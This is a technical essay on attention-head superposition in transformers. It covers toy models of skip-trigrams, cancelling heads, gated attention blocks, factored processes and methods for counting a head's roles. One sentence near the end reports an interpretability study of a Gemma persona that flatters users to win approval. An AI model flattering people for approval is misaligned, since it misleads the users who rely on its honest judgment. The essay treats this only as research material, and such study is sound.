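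One head can handle only one such rule without errors. When there were more rules than heads, the trained models spread each rule over at least two heads. In an invented example with two heads and three rules, head A adds 2 to the logit of "mind", 1.5 to "eye" and −1 to "bay" when it attends to "keep". Head B adds 2 to "bay", 1.5 to "eye" and −1 to "mind".

| Current token | Attends to "keep" | mind | bay | eye |
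|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | Head A | **2** | −1 | 1.5 |
| at | Head B | −1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| an | Both | 1 | 1 | **3** |

No single head makes the model complete "keep an" with "eye". With head B removed, the model completes it with "mind", so a researcher who studied only head A would misunderstand how the model produces "eye". Anthropic drew the same lesson in its note and urged caution in studying heads one at a time.

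Two months later the group partly withdrew the interpretation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reports that two heads can handle many OV-incoherent rules without error. One head attends from the current token to itself and predicts as if "keep" had occurred. If "keep" is present, the other head attends to it and writes nothing; otherwise, it attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output.

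| Text so far | Self-attending head | Cancelling head | Total for "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … at | +3 | 0, attends to "keep" | +3 |
| look … at | +3 | −3, attends to "at" | 0 |

Together the two heads predict "bay" after "at" only if "keep" occurred. In models trained on the task, the roles were less cleanly divided, and each head handled a subset of the rules. Still, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah wrote that they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

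Critics argue that the task consists of two operations, copying and cancelling, so a model with two or more heads has enough heads for both. They say the model seemed to have too few heads only because the researchers counted every skip-trigram as a separate operation. An algorithm that doesn't match the units researchers expect may still be exact and simple, and they may just not have understood it yet.

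I find this objection convincing for the 2023 model. It also matters in practice, because an attention detector would label the cancelling head a "keep" head, even though the head affects the output only where it doesn't attend to "keep".

### Why a head is more than a set of skip-trigrams

The cancelling head relies on the softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one. Attending to "keep" therefore takes attention away from the current token, and the head's output depends on tokens it isn't reading. Elhage and colleagues had described one-layer models without MLP layers as collections of skip-trigrams, and some researchers objected that such models can do things that no collection of skip-trigrams can.

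Take four texts about turning a corner: "north left now west", "north right now east", "south left now east" and "south right now west". The model has to predict the last word. "North" is followed by "west" half the time and so is "left", so no single earlier token helps. Nor does adding up the evidence. Let n, s, l and r be the amounts that "north", "south", "left" and "right" add to the logit of "west" minus the logit of "east". The four texts require:

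$$n + l > 0,\qquad s + r > 0,\qquad n + r < 0,\qquad s + l < 0$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives n + s + l + r > 0, and adding the last two gives n + s + l + r < 0, so no set of numbers satisfies all the inequalities.

Two heads can do this task by splitting the cases. If "south" is present, head C attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head C attends to the turn and raises "west" for "left" and "east" for "right". If "north" is present, head D attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, head D attends to the turn and raises "east" for "left" and "west" for "right".

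Defenders of the older picture reply that the QK and OV matrices still hold every skip-trigram, and that a strong one can block a weaker one. That is a fair description of heads C and D. But this blocking means a researcher can't work out what the model does from the list of skip-trigrams alone, because which ones compete depends on which tokens tend to occur together.

### Two heads that divide up the evidence

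Another toy model reversed the problem. Its current token was always the same, and the right answer depended on two earlier signals, each a number from 1 to 4. The order didn't matter, so there were ten possible pairs, each with its own answer. The researchers called this the OV-coherent case.

A model with one layer and two heads solved the task perfectly. Each head had a strict ranking of the signals and attended only to the highest-ranked signal present. In one example, one head's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1 and the other's was the reverse, 1, 4, 3, 2, so together the heads always attended to both signals.

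The order in which a head prefers signals also gives information about the signal it ignores. Suppose the signals are 3 and 4. The head that prefers 2 attends to 3, which rules out a 2, so it raises the answers for the pairs 3–3, 3–4 and 1–3. The other head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises the answers for 4–4, 3–4 and 2–4. Only 3–4 gets a contribution from both heads.

The objection was that a single head could have solved the task. A head with at least four internal dimensions can store each signal in its own direction, and its OV circuit can map each one to the matching answers. One of the researchers accepted this and agreed that interference between heads is not enough to establish superposition. But two heads with one internal dimension each, too small to store the signals this way, also solved the task. Models with two larger heads usually still learned the preference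 orders, though the single-head solution was available. Training can therefore spread an operation over several heads even when one head could perform it.

### A model that is short of heads by design

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) describes a model that avoids the argument about what to count. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated five artificial heads with random, highly sparse OV weights and attention patterns. They passed the heads' combined output through a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) and trained a smaller model to reproduce the result with two heads. The smaller model used the same learned matrix to mix the five attention patterns and the five sets of OV weights into two of each.

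The five operations formed a regular geometric pattern, similar to the patterns features form when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The pattern usually didn't appear when the OV weights were dense instead of sparse.

This is the clearest case of superposition among the toy models, since five random operations can't turn out to be only two. It is also the least like a transformer, because the small model was given the five attention patterns and only had to mix them, whereas a real head has to compute its pattern from its own queries and keys.

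### Undoing the sharing

*Gated Attention Blocks*, a project from a 2023 research training programme, tried to reverse the spreading. It trains a replacement layer with twice as many heads to reproduce the original layer's output. Each new head has a gate between 0 and 1 for every pair of tokens, computed from extra query and key weights. The gate multiplies the head's attention weight, so a gate of 0 stops information from passing.

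Training also penalises opening several heads' gates on the same pair of tokens. The penalty is a norm with an exponent of 0.6, which makes it about 1.6 times as large for two half-open gates as for one fully open gate. Training therefore favours solutions in which a single head handles each pair.

The main test used a one-layer model with four heads and five OV-incoherent rules. Four of the rules each had a head that could handle that rule alone, and all four heads shared the fifth. In the eight-head replacement, every rule had its own head, and the model still gave the right answer for a rule when any or all of the other heads were removed.

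This shows that the method can produce a tidier layer, but not that the gates made it tidier. The project didn't extensively compare the gated layer with an ordinary eight-head layer, or with a gated layer without the penalty. With eight heads for five rules, there is little reason for rules to share a head even without gates. The project also didn't check closely whether the new layer computes its output as the old one did, so the roles of its heads could describe a different algorithm. The four-head model wasn't really short of heads either, since two are enough for any number of such rules.

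The gates also wouldn't penalise sharing between heads that attend to different tokens, as in the OV-coherent model, or between heads in different layers. One critic described another case, in which three operations each have to copy more information than one head can hold. Heads 1 and 2 could share one operation, heads 2 and 3 another, and heads 1 and 3 the last. Six heads could do the same work in three separate pairs, but either arrangement opens two gates per operation, so the penalty doesn't favour the separate pairs.

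### Independent computations in shared heads

In skip-trigram models, it was unclear which operations to count. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses data for which the right computation is known exactly. The training sequences come from several hidden processes, called factors, running side by side. Each token encodes the outputs of all the factors, and to predict the next token the model has to keep a separate running estimate for each factor.

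Earlier work found that models represent these estimates separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026) trained small transformers on five factors. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each factor separately would take 10. During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell to about 10, with each factor in its own subspace at right angles to the others. The models tended towards this arrangement even when the factors weren't fully independent and separating them made predictions worse. For single processes, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025) showed that theory can predict a head's attention pattern and OV vectors.

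*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that a model with a separate subspace for each factor need not have a separate head for each. Some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on one, and some contributed to several. The mix depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. The theory fixes only the total contribution to each factor's subspace, which can be divided among the heads in many ways.

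Two factors are enough to see why. Suppose that for factor 1, a token n places back should count 0.7ⁿ, and for factor 2, (−0.7)ⁿ. Attention weights can't be negative, so no head can produce the second pattern directly. An OV circuit can flip a sign, however. Here are two invented solutions, leaving aside the rescaling that makes each head's weights sum to one:

| | 0 back | 1 back | 2 back | 3 back | Multiplier for factor 1 | Multiplier for factor 2 |
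|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Solution 1** | | | | | | |
| Head E | 1 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head F | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.343 | 1 | −1 |
| **Solution 2** | | | | | | |
| Head G | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.343 | 1 | 1 |
| Head H | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.343 | 0 | −2 |

In solution 1, both heads serve both factors. In solution 2, head G serves both and head H serves only factor 2. In both solutions, the sum of the heads' weights, each multiplied by its head's multiplier, is 1, 0.7, 0.49, 0.343 for factor 1 and 1, −0.7, 0.49, −0.343 for factor 2. Heads E and F look odd by themselves, since the task doesn't require a head to skip every other token. There are two factors and two heads, so this is polysemanticity without superposition.

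That sum is a simple version of the paper's "effective subspace attention". This measure combines the attention patterns with the effect of the OV circuits on one factor's subspace, giving a single number for each pair of tokens. The number can match the theory even when individual heads look meaningless. Multitoken transcoders similarly mix the patterns of several heads into one pattern for a feature.

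The number of heads needed depends on more than the number of factors. Before running experiments of this kind, researchers predicted that two factors with the same positive decay rate could share one head. They expected rates of 0.7 and 0.3 to need two heads, 0.7 and −0.3 to need three, and 0.7 and −0.7 to need only two, because of the trick in the table. If that is right, even the number of operations in a layer depends on whether the operations' attention patterns are compatible.

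The method works in these models because the researchers know each factor's subspace in advance. In a language model, they would have to find the subspaces first, but the mismatch does seem to occur there too. Jain and colleagues studied three personas in Gemma and found that the one that flatters to win approval had the most concentrated representation. Adding a few directions to the residual stream reproduced nearly all of its behaviour, yet no head was specific to it. A compact representation is therefore poor evidence for a dedicated head.

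### When several behaviours are one role

L5H3's matrices show that currency and capital are a single role, which its behaviour alone left unclear. When the head attends to "Japan", it writes the same output whether the next word should be "yen" or "Tokyo", because its OV circuit doesn't distinguish the two cases. They count as one role even if later layers use only one part of the output. The word-ending role is separate because it uses a different term in both matrices.

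In a real head, the terms are not known in advance. Luger and colleagues plotted the queries, keys and outputs of the line width head and looked for clusters. This method suggests a number of roles, but the number depends on where one draws the boundaries. Jermyn and colleagues tried to find natural boundaries in an 18-layer model. They grouped the features of a multitoken transcoder by how much each one relied on each head, and varied the number of groups over several orders of magnitude. The group sizes formed a smooth curve with no break, although the researchers had expected many small groups for narrow rules like skip-trigrams and a few large ones for general copying. Autoencoders trained on two layers at once gave the same result. Clustering may therefore give no natural number of roles.

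Another approach is to test whether the head itself treats two inputs alike. Luger and colleagues did this for the answer selection head by checking which features pointed in similar directions after passing through its key weights. The two-term matrix suggests a sharper test, which is to pair the query from one behaviour with the key from the other. In L5H3, a payment query paired with the first piece of a split word scores 0. If the QK matrix were a single term, 4(q₁ + q₂)(k₁ + k₂)ᵀ, that pair would score 4, as would every other combination. The head would then have one broad rule for where to attend, and its two behaviours would differ only because different tokens were present in the text. The line width head would suit this test, since placing the last digits of a year straight after the first piece of a long word would show whether years and split words follow one rule.

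Counting the independent terms in a matrix looks more objective than either. *Beyond Components* splits heads into singular directions, which are pairs of input and output directions ordered by strength and at right angles to each other, and reports independent computations within single heads on tasks including IOI. For L5H3, this would correctly give two terms. It might not give the right two, though, because the same matrix has more than one such decomposition:

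$$4\,q_1k_1^\top + 4\,q_2k_2^\top = 2\,(q_1+q_2)(k_1+k_2)^\top + 2\,(q_1-q_2)(k_1-k_2)^\top$$

Both sides are valid, but only the left side matches the roles. We prefer it because payment and split words seldom occur together in the text. The number of terms can also differ greatly from the number of roles. An induction head needs many OV directions to copy many different words, and few people would call each direction a role.

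The most demanding test is to split the head into parts and check that together they reproduce it. For L5H3, one part would keep only the country terms and the other only the word-ending terms, each with its own softmax.

| Text | Original head | The two parts added together |
|---|---|---|
| Japan pays in | 0.96c | 0.96c |
| parts are inter·change | 0.95e | 0.95e |
| Japan pays inter·change | 0.49c + 0.49e | 0.95c + 0.95e |
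| Niger pays in | 0.96c + 0.96e | 0.96c + 0.33e |

If a head is split into parts by role, the parts exactly match the head when only one role is active, but not when the roles interfere. Interference is rare in ordinary text, so the average match would be good even if the split failed in those cases, and a researcher should therefore look at the failures too. If the split never failed, that would mean the roles did not compete.

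Requiring the parts to reproduce the head well doesn't limit their number. Splitting the country role into European countries and all others would reproduce the head about as well, so a method for counting roles must also penalise extra parts. Bushnaq and colleagues penalise splits that need many parts on any one input. They also propose merging parts that the model tends to need together, which would join L5H3's payment query to its country key and keep both apart from the word-ending terms. Merging leaves fewer active parts but makes them larger, so the count still depends on how heavily one penalises number and size. They seldom used merging, because they found the unmerged parts easy enough to interpret.
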